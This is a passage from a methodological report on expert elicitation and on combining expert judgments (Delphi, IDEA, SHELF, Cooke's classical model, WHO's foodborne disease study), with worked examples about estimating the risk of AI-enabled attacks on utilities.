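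The four-step question also does not define "best guess", which could mean the most likely value, the median or the mean, and experts are not asked how the remaining 30% is divided between values below 2% and values above 14%. An analyst who needs a full distribution, or wants to score experts with Cooke's method, has to ask more questions or make assumptions. The three-quantile format avoids both problems, so it is the better choice if the experts have had enough training to use it.

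### How Delphi, IDEA and SHELF work

The analyst could simply combine these individual answers. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF first give experts a chance to learn from one another.

In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends each expert the questions and collects their answers and reasons privately. Suppose seven experts estimate what share of attacks on a certain type of utility will succeed, and they answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 60%. The facilitator reports the median, 5%, and perhaps the range of the middle five estimates, 2% to 20%. She also circulates the reasons without names. The expert who answered 60% might explain that criminals can buy stolen staff passwords cheaply, while the one who answered 1% might point out that these utilities also require a physical security key.

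In the second round, everyone answers again. The first expert may drop to 15% after learning about the keys, while another may go up from 4% to 10%, knowing that many utilities exempt contractors from using them. The facilitator reports the new answers and reasons, and may ask anyone still far from the median to explain why. She stops when the panel agrees or the answers no longer change much, which often takes two or three rounds.

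IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the private estimates but lets experts talk to each other between rounds. Hemming and colleagues ran their study by conference call and email over five weeks. Participants had two weeks to investigate the questions and send in their first estimates. They then saw a graph of their group's answers under code names and spent ten days exchanging comments through a facilitator, who asked people at both extremes to explain their reasoning. They then gave a second private estimate, and the analysts averaged the answers. Some users of IDEA instead apply performance weights, which give more influence to experts who have done well on seed questions.

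The discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, and the facilitator does not ask for agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biotechnology, and its participants scored anonymously in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort the scores.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion the most. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. Experts review the evidence together and then privately write down their judgments, for example a median and the quartiles that divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing why the curves differ, the experts work out a single distribution together. The facilitator tells them what the distribution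 implies, such as a 5% chance that more than 40% of attacks succeed, and they adjust it until they can accept it.

Under SHELF, the group chooses the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts do not all have to believe it themselves. If half the panel thinks that about 2% of attacks succeed and the other half thinks that about 40% do, and both have good arguments, such an observer would be very unsure. The group should then choose a wide distribution that covers both views instead of settling on 20%, which nobody believes.

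| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Estimates and reasons are anonymous | Both estimates are private, but experts may know who is speaking | First estimates are private, but the group makes the final judgment openly |
| Discussion | Written reasons, passed on by the facilitator | Open discussion, in person or online | Long discussion led by a facilitator |
| Is consensus sought? | Often, though some studies stop when answers are stable | No | Yes, on a distribution the group can accept |
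| Final answer | Usually the median | Average of the second estimates | One agreed distribution |

Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But it makes it harder to ask follow-up questions or judge whether someone has first-hand knowledge. In an open discussion like SHELF's, a panel can defer to the one member who has run a utility's security team, but it can also defer to the most confident speaker. Baret and colleagues warn that a badly managed discussion can lead to groupthink and overconfidence, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

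IDEA seems the best default for AI risks because AI and security specialists need to talk to each other, and its private second estimates preserve any remaining disagreement. SHELF may be better for a few especially important quantities if an experienced facilitator is available.

### Whether feedback and discussion improve accuracy

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of getting estimates from a group. Compared with averaging the answers of people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. However, the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

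Many of these experiments, like Dalkey's, used students, and many reported only averages or medians back to the panel, without the reasons behind the estimates. Their results may therefore understate how well Delphi works with specialists, because a specialist can learn more from a colleague's reasons than from a median.

Later tests of IDEA used people with relevant knowledge. In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, participants' average accuracy improved after discussion. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 36 of the 44 people who changed any of their best guesses became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of one correct interval out of 13.

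However, averaging removed about twice as much error as feedback and discussion did. On Hemming and colleagues' measure of error, where zero is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After feedback and discussion, the groups' error fell to 0.027 in the second round. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so people may have improved just because they took a second look.

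Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had estimated that divers would see 60 crown-of-thorns starfish in each two-minute survey of a reef. During the discussion, he realised his mistake and changed his answer to 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The analysts also found that two of their 14 questions were ambiguous, although the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording.

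This kind of benefit is probably larger for AI risks, because experts can easily picture different things. When the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could pass a test of adult skills, some considered only the test's own questions, while others took the questions as examples of a much broader ability. Discussion revealed this difference. Several experts said during the meeting how they would change their ratings, but none changed them when the OECD invited revisions afterward. An analyst should therefore collect the second estimates before the meeting ends.

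### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

Delphi panels usually converge, but experts can converge without learning anything or getting closer to the right answer. Suppose nobody gives reasons for the seven first-round estimates (1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 60%), and everyone moves three-quarters of the way towards the median. The estimates now run from 4% to about 19%. The panel looks much more certain, but its median is still 5%, so it is no more accurate. If the true rate is 20%, it now falls outside the panel's range, which included it in the first round.

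Defenders of Delphi reply that the median shifts towards the better-informed experts, because those who know little have the most to learn and should move furthest, while those who know more should hold their position. This can happen, but an analyst cannot assume that it has. Hemming and colleagues found no correlation between how accurate people were in the first round and how much they changed their estimates. They also saw little sign of groupthink, since most participants were reluctant to change their answers at all. But Karger and colleagues have found that other teams, even of superforecasters, struggle to limit conformity.

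Sackman had a related objection to Delphi. He thought that the method pressured experts to conform and that many studies used vague questions and poorly chosen panels. Goldschmidt (1975), in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, agreed that many Delphi studies were bad but argued that Sackman had confused the method with its worst applications. Coates (1975), in *In Defense of Delphi*, thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi's value lay in making people deliberate about complex issues and not in producing reliable data.

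Goldschmidt's reply is fair, though it means readers have to judge each study on its own merits. Coates's reply does not help a risk assessor much, because if a Delphi study is mainly useful for making experts think, its final probability needs other support before anyone relies on it.

The analyst can make convergence easier to judge by publishing the estimates from every round and the reasons experts gave for changing them. If an expert went from 60% to 15% after learning about security keys, readers can check whether utilities use them. If she lowered her estimate only because everyone else had given a lower number, the panel's first-round range is probably a better guide to how uncertain the panel should be.

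## Scoring experts with seed questions: Cooke's classical model

A panel can agree and still be wrong, so an analyst needs evidence about its members that does not depend on agreement. In Cooke's classical model, this evidence comes from seed questions, usually about ten, for which each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst scores these answers and uses the scores to weight each expert's answers to the target questions.

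The model is meant for quantities, such as an attack's success rate or the number of attacks in a year. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane report in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021) that this version has rarely been applied and needs many more seed questions. They also warn against mixing the two kinds of question. An assessor who wants the probability of at least one grid attack next year may therefore do better to ask experts for the average number of attacks per year and calculate the probability from that.

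### The calibration score

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If her probabilities are right, the expected shares of true answers in these bins, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N seed questions, the analyst counts the true values in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The gap between s and p is

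I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. Statisticians call this quantity relative information. It is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart.

Even an expert whose probabilities are right will usually show some gap. With ten questions a gap is unavoidable, because 5% of ten is half a question. The analyst therefore calculates how often such an expert would, by chance, show a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the questions are independent and there are many of them, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (there are four bins, but the first three shares determine the fourth). The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the expert's value of 2N·I(s, p). This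 is the p-value from a test of the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right.

Suppose Expert A and Expert B each answer ten seed questions. Two of the true values fall outside A's 90% intervals, one on each side. Six fall outside B's, three on each side.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Observed shares, s | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
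| Two outer bins | 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.1386 | 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.0751 |
| Two inner bins | 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0942 | 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.3244 |
| I(s, p) | 0.0444 | 0.7507 |
| 2N·I(s, p), with N = 10 | 0.888 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

The last row comes from the right-tail chi-square function found in any spreadsheet. Hanea and Nane use the same counts and report a score for B on the order of 10⁻², but the formula gives 0.0018.

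B's score means that an expert whose probabilities were right would do this badly only about 18 times in 10,000. A's score means that such an expert would often do no better than A, not that A has an 83% chance of being well calibrated. With ten seeds, 0.83 is the highest possible score, since no other set of counts comes closer to p. An exact calculation would give A a score of 1, because the chi-square distribution is only an approximation for so few questions. For B, the exact figure is about 0.0015, so the approximation matters little.

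Analysts often call an expert well calibrated if she scores above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006 and found that 73% were below this threshold.

### The information score

The information score, which guards against needlessly wide intervals, compares an expert's distribution with a background distribution that is the same for everyone, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a range. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of that range that her four bins take up. Her score on one question is

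0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The grid security specialist's answers of 1%, 6% and 30% for the success rate of attacks divide the range from 0% to 100% into bins that cover 1%, 5%, 24% and 70% of it. The four terms are 0.08, 0.99, 0.28 and −0.13, so her score is 1.22. Someone who answered 5%, 50% and 95% would score zero, because those answers reproduce the background distribution. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the seed questions.

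The score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, so an expert with a wide interval can score as high as one with a narrow interval. In an example from Hanea and Nane, one expert answers 40, 50 and 60 and another answers 15, 17 and 75. The second expert's 90% interval is three times as wide, but both score about 1.15 because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

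The analyst also has to choose the background range. The standard rule starts with the smallest range that contains every expert's 5% and 95% quantiles and, for a seed question, the true value. It then extends that range at both ends by an overshoot, usually 10% of its width. If the panel's quantiles run from 1% to 61%, the width is 60 points, the overshoot is 6 points, and the background range runs from −5% to 67%. A negative success rate is impossible, so for percentages the analyst should use 0% to 100%. If the panel's answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, as estimates of financial damage might, Hanea and Nane advise a background that is even on a logarithmic scale.

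Because the range depends on the whole panel, one member's very wide interval can change everyone's information score. Scores from different panels are therefore not comparable. A large overshoot also makes all the experts look informative and hides the differences between them.

The range also caps the worst outcome the model can represent, which is a greater worry for anyone assessing disasters. The model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin, so it puts her top 5% between her 95% quantile and the end of the range. Suppose the panel's lowest 5% quantile for the damage from an attack is close to zero and its highest 95% quantile is $10 billion. With an even background, the range ends at about $11 billion. The expert who gave the $10 billion figure thinks there is a 5% chance of something worse, and might have $100 billion in mind, but the model puts all of that 5% between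 $10 billion and $11 billion. An analyst who cares about the extreme tail should ask the experts about it directly.

Very small percentages also cause trouble. Experts sometimes give 0% as their 5% quantile, which is not allowed because a percentage can't fall below 0%. Hanea and Nane say that analysts usually fix this by adding a tiny number, such as 10⁻⁸. If the range starts at 0%, this makes the lowest bin extremely narrow. Had the grid specialist answered 0% instead of 1%, her information score would have risen from 1.22 to about 2.06, although she would hardly have told the analyst anything more. It is better to ask her again for a number above 0%.

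### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight:

weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose A has an information score of 1 and B, who gives narrower intervals, has a score of 2. Without a cut-off, A's weight is 0.828 × 1 = 0.828 and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036. A gets 0.828/0.8316, or 99.6% of the total, although B is twice as informative. With a cut-off of 0.05, B's weight is 0 and A gets 100% of the total.

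To match A's weight, B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A. Among the 322 experts in the studies before 2006, information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81. Calibration therefore determines who gets substantial weight, and information mostly separates experts with similar calibration. Cooke intended this, since a confident expert who is usually wrong is worse than an uninformative one.

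The final distribution is a weighted mixture. For any value x, the combined probability that the truth is at most x is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … 

where w₁ is the first expert's share of the weight and F₁(x) is the probability she gives. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that more than 30% of attacks succeed, and B thinks there is a 50% chance. The mixture gives 0.996 × 5% + 0.004 × 50%, or about 5.2%. Equal weights would give 27.5%. The choice of weights can clearly matter more than anything the panel said in discussion.

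Cooke's papers call such a mixture a "decision maker", though it is a virtual expert. It has its own quantiles for the seed questions, so the analyst can score its calibration and information. She usually uses these scores to choose the cut-off. She tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, which drops the experts one by one from the worst upwards, and keeps the cut-off whose mixture has the highest product of the two scores.

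This procedure can give zero weight to a well-calibrated expert. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a study in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts predicted Dutch office rents. The first manager had a calibration score of 0.33 and the second 0.15, while the other three experts were all below 0.05. The risk analyst with the highest information score had the lowest calibration score, 0.00006. Multiplying the two scores without a cut-off would have given the first manager about 66% of the weight and the second about 33%. The best cut-off gave the first manager all of it, even though the second was well calibrated by the usual standard.

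One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Weight can also become concentrated without such a high cut-off. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, a panel of nine experts estimated the 30-day risk of death for patients with a broken hip. Only two scored above 0.05 on the 14 seed questions. Both were surgical residents, still in training, and together they received 93% of the weight. Their estimates were lower than the panel's average, so performance weighting reduced the estimated risk for every patient described.

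An expert with zero weight still affects the result a little, because her quantiles help set the background range. Analysts often check how much the result depends on each expert by leaving them out one at a time and recalculating.

The weights described so far are global, meaning that each expert has one weight for all questions. With item-specific weights, the analyst replaces each expert's average information score with their score on the particular question. Suppose two experts have the same calibration score and the same average information score, so their global weights are equal. On a question about writing malware, the first gives a concentrated answer with an information score of 2.0, and the second gives a vague one with a score of 0.5. Item weights give the first expert 80% of the weight on that question. Item weights help if experts know where their knowledge is weak and widen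 their intervals there. Cooke and Goossens found some anecdotal evidence that item weights work better as experts get more training, and say that analysts normally use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better.

### Why honest answers pay in the long run

An expert who knows how the scoring works might try to gain influence by giving narrower intervals than her beliefs justify. Cooke chose the weighting formula partly to prevent this. He proved that, over many seed questions, an expert maximizes her expected weight only by stating the probabilities she believes. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

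To see why, suppose an expert states 90% intervals that she expects to miss the true value 20% of the time, equally often on each side. If she is right, the observed shares will be close to (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the same as A's. These shares give a calibration score of 0.83 with ten seeds, 0.22 with 50 and 0.03 with 100, because 2N·I(s, p) grows in proportion to N. Her information score is slightly higher than honest intervals would have given her, but with enough seeds her calibration score falls below any cut-off above zero, which is why the proof needs such a cut-off.

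This guarantee has two limits. First, it covers only the expert's average, because the analyst pools all her answers before counting. If half her intervals have an 80% chance of containing the truth and the other half are certain to contain it, she will look like someone whose intervals all have a 90% chance.

The proof also has little bearing on a set of only ten questions. An honest expert expects one miss in ten, but the best possible score is 0.55 with no misses, 0.68 with one, and 0.83 with two, one on each side. An expert who narrows her intervals slightly may therefore lose nothing. She would find it hard to exploit this reliably, since she doesn't know the answers, but her incentive to be honest is much weaker than the proof suggests.

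Given these complications, an analyst might prefer to choose the weights that make the mixture score best on the seeds, but when Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data, the weights generally did not reflect how well the individual experts had done. In the office rent study, combining the first and third managers would have scored better than using the first alone, but it would have given weight to the third manager and none to the second, who was better calibrated than the third. Experts would have little reason to answer honestly, or to accept the result, if better answers could get them less weight.

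### What the scores miss

The calibration score depends on how many true values fall in each bin, not on how far an answer missed. If an expert's 95% quantile is 30%, a true value of 31% and a true value of 90% count as the same miss. In the office rent study, the equally weighted mixture had a calibration score of only 0.06, because 4 of the 16 true rents were above its medians, but its medians were slightly closer to the truth than those of the performance-weighted mixture.

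Hanea and Nane give a stranger example, in which an expert is penalised for being exactly right. Two experts answer ten questions with identical 90% intervals and differ only in four of their medians. One has bin counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 and scores 0.83. The other gets four medians exactly right, but the rule puts a true value that equals the median in the bin below it, so her counts are 1, 6, 2, 1 and she scores only 0.39.

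Hanea and Nane sensibly advise against reading much into the difference between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39, since both experts are well calibrated. But if the two experts are about equally informative, the weighting formula still gives the first roughly twice the weight of the second.

More seed questions would not solve this problem. They make it easier to tell a good expert from a bad one, but they do not help to rank the good ones. The score is a p-value, so an expert whose probabilities are exactly right is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, however many seeds there are. If two such experts have independent scores, there is a 50% chance that one will score at least twice as high as the other.

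The same miscalibration also lowers an expert's score more when there are more seed questions. If B answered 20 questions with the same shares, B's score would fall from 0.0018 to about 0.000001. To compare experts from two studies, an analyst should therefore keep each expert's observed shares but use the smaller study's N in the formula for both. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they say this is based on experience, not research.

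If everyone on the panel does badly, the weights can be misleading. Suppose three experts are about equally informative and have calibration scores of 0.0001, 0.000001 and 0.0000001. The first gets almost 99% of the weight, although she is very poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice in such cases. It helps to look at the raw scores as well as the final weights.

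The formula also assumes the seeds are independent. The 16 seeds in the office rent study were rents in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht in each of four quarters. Rents in one city rarely change much from one quarter to the next, so an expert who was wrong about Utrecht in the first quarter was probably wrong all year. The formula would count this as four separate errors. The same thing would happen on a cybersecurity panel if half the seeds depended on whether there had been a wave of ransomware that year. Sixteen related questions may provide only as much evidence as five or six unrelated ones, which would make the scores look more decisive than they are.

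Analysts can test how sensitive the weights are to individual seed questions by dropping one question at a time. In the office rent study, dropping any one of eight seed questions changed the final distributions about as much as the experts differed from one another, which is a large effect for a single question.

These problems all concern how well the score measures performance on the seed questions. No scoring formula can settle whether that performance predicts performance on the target questions.

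### The World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease

The largest practical test of the model came from the World Health Organization (WHO), which wanted to know how much illness contaminated food causes. Many of the microbes responsible also spread through water, soil, animals and other people. For most countries, nobody had measured how much each route contributes, so WHO asked experts. It chose the classical model mainly because the seed questions let it check the experts' judgment.

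*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes how WHO's advisers found candidates by peer nomination. They deliberately did not select on publications, because this would have excluded field workers and food safety staff in developing countries. They enrolled 72 unpaid experts and placed them on panels according to the hazard and region they knew, with many serving on several panels.

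Facilitators put the seed questions to each expert in one-to-one telephone interviews, and the experts could not look anything up. Hald and colleagues report ten to twelve questions in each set. Examples include the rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections in the European Union in 2012, which the EU's food safety agency had yet to report, and the share of vegetables that were imported in the region that relied most on imports. The experts then answered the target questions in spreadsheets, such as what percentage of a disease's cases in a region came from food.

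The experts' scores were poor. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only four of the 72 experts (about 6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% in other recent studies. They blame the conditions, which is plausible because the study ran remotely in five languages, and neither the experts nor the facilitators had done anything like it before. But some of the seeds were also quite far from the experts' daily work. For example, a microbiologist who knows a great deal about how *Salmonella* spreads may know little about the vegetable trade.

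The more confident experts tended to be worse calibrated. The rank correlation between information and calibration scores was −0.40 across 72 experts, which is very unlikely to be chance. Giving more weight to confident experts would therefore have favoured those who were worse calibrated. The correlation was weaker among the better-calibrated experts, which suggests that an analyst can safely reward informativeness after removing the worst performers.

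Equally weighted mixtures generally had acceptable calibration scores, even though almost none of the individual experts did, because a mixture of conflicting narrow distributions is wide enough to contain the true value more often. But these mixtures were less informative, with an average information score of about 0.5, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Performance-weighted mixtures averaged 1.14, and only one of the 112 distinct panels had one with a calibration score below 0.045. The analysts calculated these scores on the same seeds they used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. Even so, the performance-weighted mixture had the higher combined score in only 69% of the panels, compared with 97% in other recent studies.

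Despite the low individual scores, WHO used the results in its 2015 estimates of foodborne disease, according to its page *Nutrition and Food Safety*. Those estimates put the toll for 2010 at 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths.

WHO has since repeated the exercise with the same model. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports that 146 experts gave 1,463 assessments covering 29 hazards. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden of 42 foodborne* (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the hazards it studied caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021 and attributes 866 million of these to food, mainly on the basis of the experts' judgments.

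This time, specialist reviewers checked the model's results for implausible values, and WHO asked experts with outlying answers to explain them and, if necessary, revise them. The reviewers rejected the results for two parasites. For *Toxoplasma gondii*, the panel's answers did not fit the parasite's life cycle, so WHO went back to figures from the earlier elicitation. For the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, the answers contradicted field data, so WHO used a systematic review instead.

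This departs from Cooke's idea that everyone should commit to the outcome in advance, and asking outliers to reconsider risks pressuring them to conform, as happens in Delphi panels. But the reviewers were right to step in, because the seed questions tested whether the experts' intervals were generally about the right width and in the right place. An expert can pass that test and still be badly wrong about one parasite. WHO published which results it replaced and why, so outsiders can check those decisions too.

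## Combining the estimates, and whether weighting by performance helps

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that attackers will use an AI system to shut down a regional grid next year, and they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. People who use the assessment usually want one number. The mean of the five answers is 7.2% and the median is 1%. A third common rule, averaging the log-odds, gives 0.74%.

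The choice of rule can change a decision. If the attack would cost $100 million and a safeguard that prevents it costs $2 million a year, the safeguard is worth buying at 7.2% but not at 1% or 0.74%.

### What each rule assumes

Taking the mean is like assuming that one of the five experts is right and that each is equally likely to be, which gives a 7.2% probability of an attack. The highest answer, 30%, contributes 6 of those 7.2 percentage points, while the three lowest together contribute about 0.2. One expert who gives a high probability can therefore keep the mean high whatever the others answer.

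The median uses only the order of the answers, so it suits a panel whose extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as a misread question or a misplaced decimal point. But if the expert who said 30% is the only one who has investigated a break-in at a grid operator, the median discards what she knows.

To average log-odds, the analyst divides each probability by its complement to get the odds, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results and converts back. An answer of 1% has odds of 1/99 and log-odds of −4.60. The five log-odds are −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, which average −4.90. This corresponds to odds of 0.0074, or a probability of 0.74%. The rule assumes that experts err by factors, so that an answer ten times too low is about as likely as one ten times too high. That is plausible for small probabilities, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a tiny number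 carelessly:

| Rule | Original answers | If the 30% becomes 60% | If the 0.01% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2% | 13.2% | 7.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average of log-odds | 0.74% | 0.95% | 0.30% |

An expert who answers 0% forces the log-odds average to 0%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) points out this problem for the logarithmic pool, the general form of log-odds averaging.

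None of the three rules adds up separate pieces of evidence held by different experts. Suppose everyone starts from a base rate of 1%, and each of two experts has independent evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each expert estimates about 9%, so the mean, the median and the log-odds average are also about 9%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 100 and estimate about 50%. This is another reason to let experts talk before they give their final estimates. Once they have shared their evidence, they mostly disagree about how to interpret it, and averaging is a more reasonable response to that kind of disagreement.

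For a rare and severe harm, the mean seems the best default. An assessor who uses 0.74% acts as if the expert who said 30% were almost certainly wrong, usually without grounds for thinking so. But when the highest answer is 3,000 times the lowest, readers need to see all five answers.

### Combining whole distributions

Experts who give quantiles each supply a whole distribution, and the analyst can combine these by averaging either the quantiles or the probabilities. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives an example in which one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a combined interval from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be, while averaging the probabilities gives a mixture that covers both experts' intervals.

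Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued in 2013 for averaging quantiles, on the grounds that mixtures are often too wide and that averaging quantiles puts more of the probability near the middle. This makes sense if the experts' estimates differ because of small errors, but less sense if they differ because the experts disagree about how the world works.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, compared averaging experts' quantiles with taking an equally weighted mixture of their distributions, using 33 panels that had used the classical model. Averaged quantiles were more informative in all but one panel, but their calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 panels and below 0.0001 in four, while the lowest score of any equally weighted mixture was 0.04. An assessor who averages quantiles will therefore often report an interval that is much too narrow.

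Performance weighting keeps the mixture but gives the experts unequal shares of it, based on their answers to seed questions. If the expert who said 5% got 60% of the weight and the one who said 1% got the rest, the combined probability would be 3.4%. It would be 30% if all the weight went to the highest answer and 0.01% if it all went to the lowest. Because the result can fall anywhere in the panel's range, anyone using these weights is assuming that seed scores identify the experts to trust on the target questions.

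Other ways of setting unequal weights have done badly. Colson and Cooke report that weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert can produce mixtures with "unacceptably low" calibration. Weights based on the likelihood an expert assigned to the true answers reward experts for overstating their confidence.

### The record of the classical model

Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem guarantees performance weights will beat equal weights, so the case for them rests on experience. They collected 45 early panels, in which 521 experts gave about 67,000 distributions on subjects from volcanoes to bank risk, and scored each method by multiplying calibration by information. The performance-weighted mixture beat both the equally weighted mixture and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted mixture was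 identical to the best expert. The best expert came first in two of the remaining panels, and the equally weighted mixture came first in one.

Performance weighting often makes the combined estimate more concentrated with little loss of calibration. This happened in a panel on information security, whose 13 experts answered ten seed questions. The calibration score was 0.80 with equal weights and 0.71 with performance weights, so both mixtures were well calibrated, but performance weighting raised the information score from 1.01 to 1.72.

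Equal weighting sometimes produces very poorly calibrated estimates. When eight experts estimated how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the median of the equally weighted mixture. The mixture's calibration score was 0.001, compared with 0.52 when the experts were weighted by performance.

These early panels varied in design, and some date from the method's first years. Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, from 2006 to March 2015, followed a more standard procedure. Of their 320 experts, 233 (73%) had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Hanea and Nane's similar figure probably describes the same people. In about a fifth of the panels, nobody scored above 0.05.

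Performance weights gave better calibration than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, more information in 32 and a higher combined score in 31.

One of these panels estimated what foreign species brought by ships have cost the Great Lakes of North America. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics such as the commercial fish catch, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two experts. The mixture of their estimates scored 0.93 for calibration, while the equally weighted mixture of all nine scored 0.04.

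Yet the two mixtures had similar medians for the damage. They differed mainly in their 90% intervals, which were on average 34% wider with equal weights. Someone who needed only a central estimate would have lost little by ignoring the seed scores.

### Testing the weights on other questions

All these comparisons make performance weights look better than they are, because the analysts scored the mixtures on the same seeds they had used to set the weights. Suppose nine experts are all perfectly calibrated, so any difference between their scores is luck. Such experts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of the nine will average about 0.9. An analyst who gives that expert all the weight and scores her on the same seeds will report about 0.9, even though she would average 0.5 on new questions.

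The best test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. According to Colson and Cooke, analysts later learned the answers for only two of the 45 early panels and none of the 33 later ones.

The study of Dutch office rents provides a limited test of this kind. A year later, Cooke and Goossens obtained the rents of 15 properties that had been target questions. When they added these to the 16 seeds, the performance-weighted answer's calibration score rose from 0.33 to 0.82, while the equally weighted mixture's fell from 0.06 to 0.005. The advantage carried over to the target questions, but these were Dutch office rents like the seeds, and many of them probably moved together.

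Researchers otherwise rely on cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the seeds and score the weighted mixture on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, chose to use 80% of the seeds for training. A panel with ten seeds can be split into eight and two in 45 ways, so they computed the weights 45 times, scored each mixture on the two seeds left out, and averaged the results. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would score higher in at least 26 panels about seven times in 10,000.

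Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42. On average (geometric mean), the combined score for performance weights was 1.63 times that for equal weights. The gain came entirely from higher information scores. Calibration on the held-back questions was worse, averaging 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. An assessor who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome may therefore prefer equal weights.

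The gain from performance weights depended mostly on how well calibrated the best expert was. In panels where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights did 2.1 times as well as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times as well in the other panels. The number of experts, the number of seed questions, and whether the experts answered together or alone mattered less. A panel on AI risks therefore stands to gain much from performance weights only if at least one member is very well calibrated, which the analyst cannot know before scoring the members.

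Cross-validation is also a noisy test. Suppose a mixture's 90% intervals contain both of two held-back values. The mixture scores 0.94 if one value is above its median and the other below, but only 0.36 if both are on the same side. For a perfectly calibrated mixture, these two outcomes are equally likely. Averaging over 45 splits reduces the noise less than averaging over 45 independent tests would, because the splits all reuse the same ten questions.

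The weights can also change greatly when a few seed questions are left out. A 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues computed weights from all 560 possible sets of 13 seeds, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, not the particular weights from any one panel.

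### Whether the best experts were just lucky

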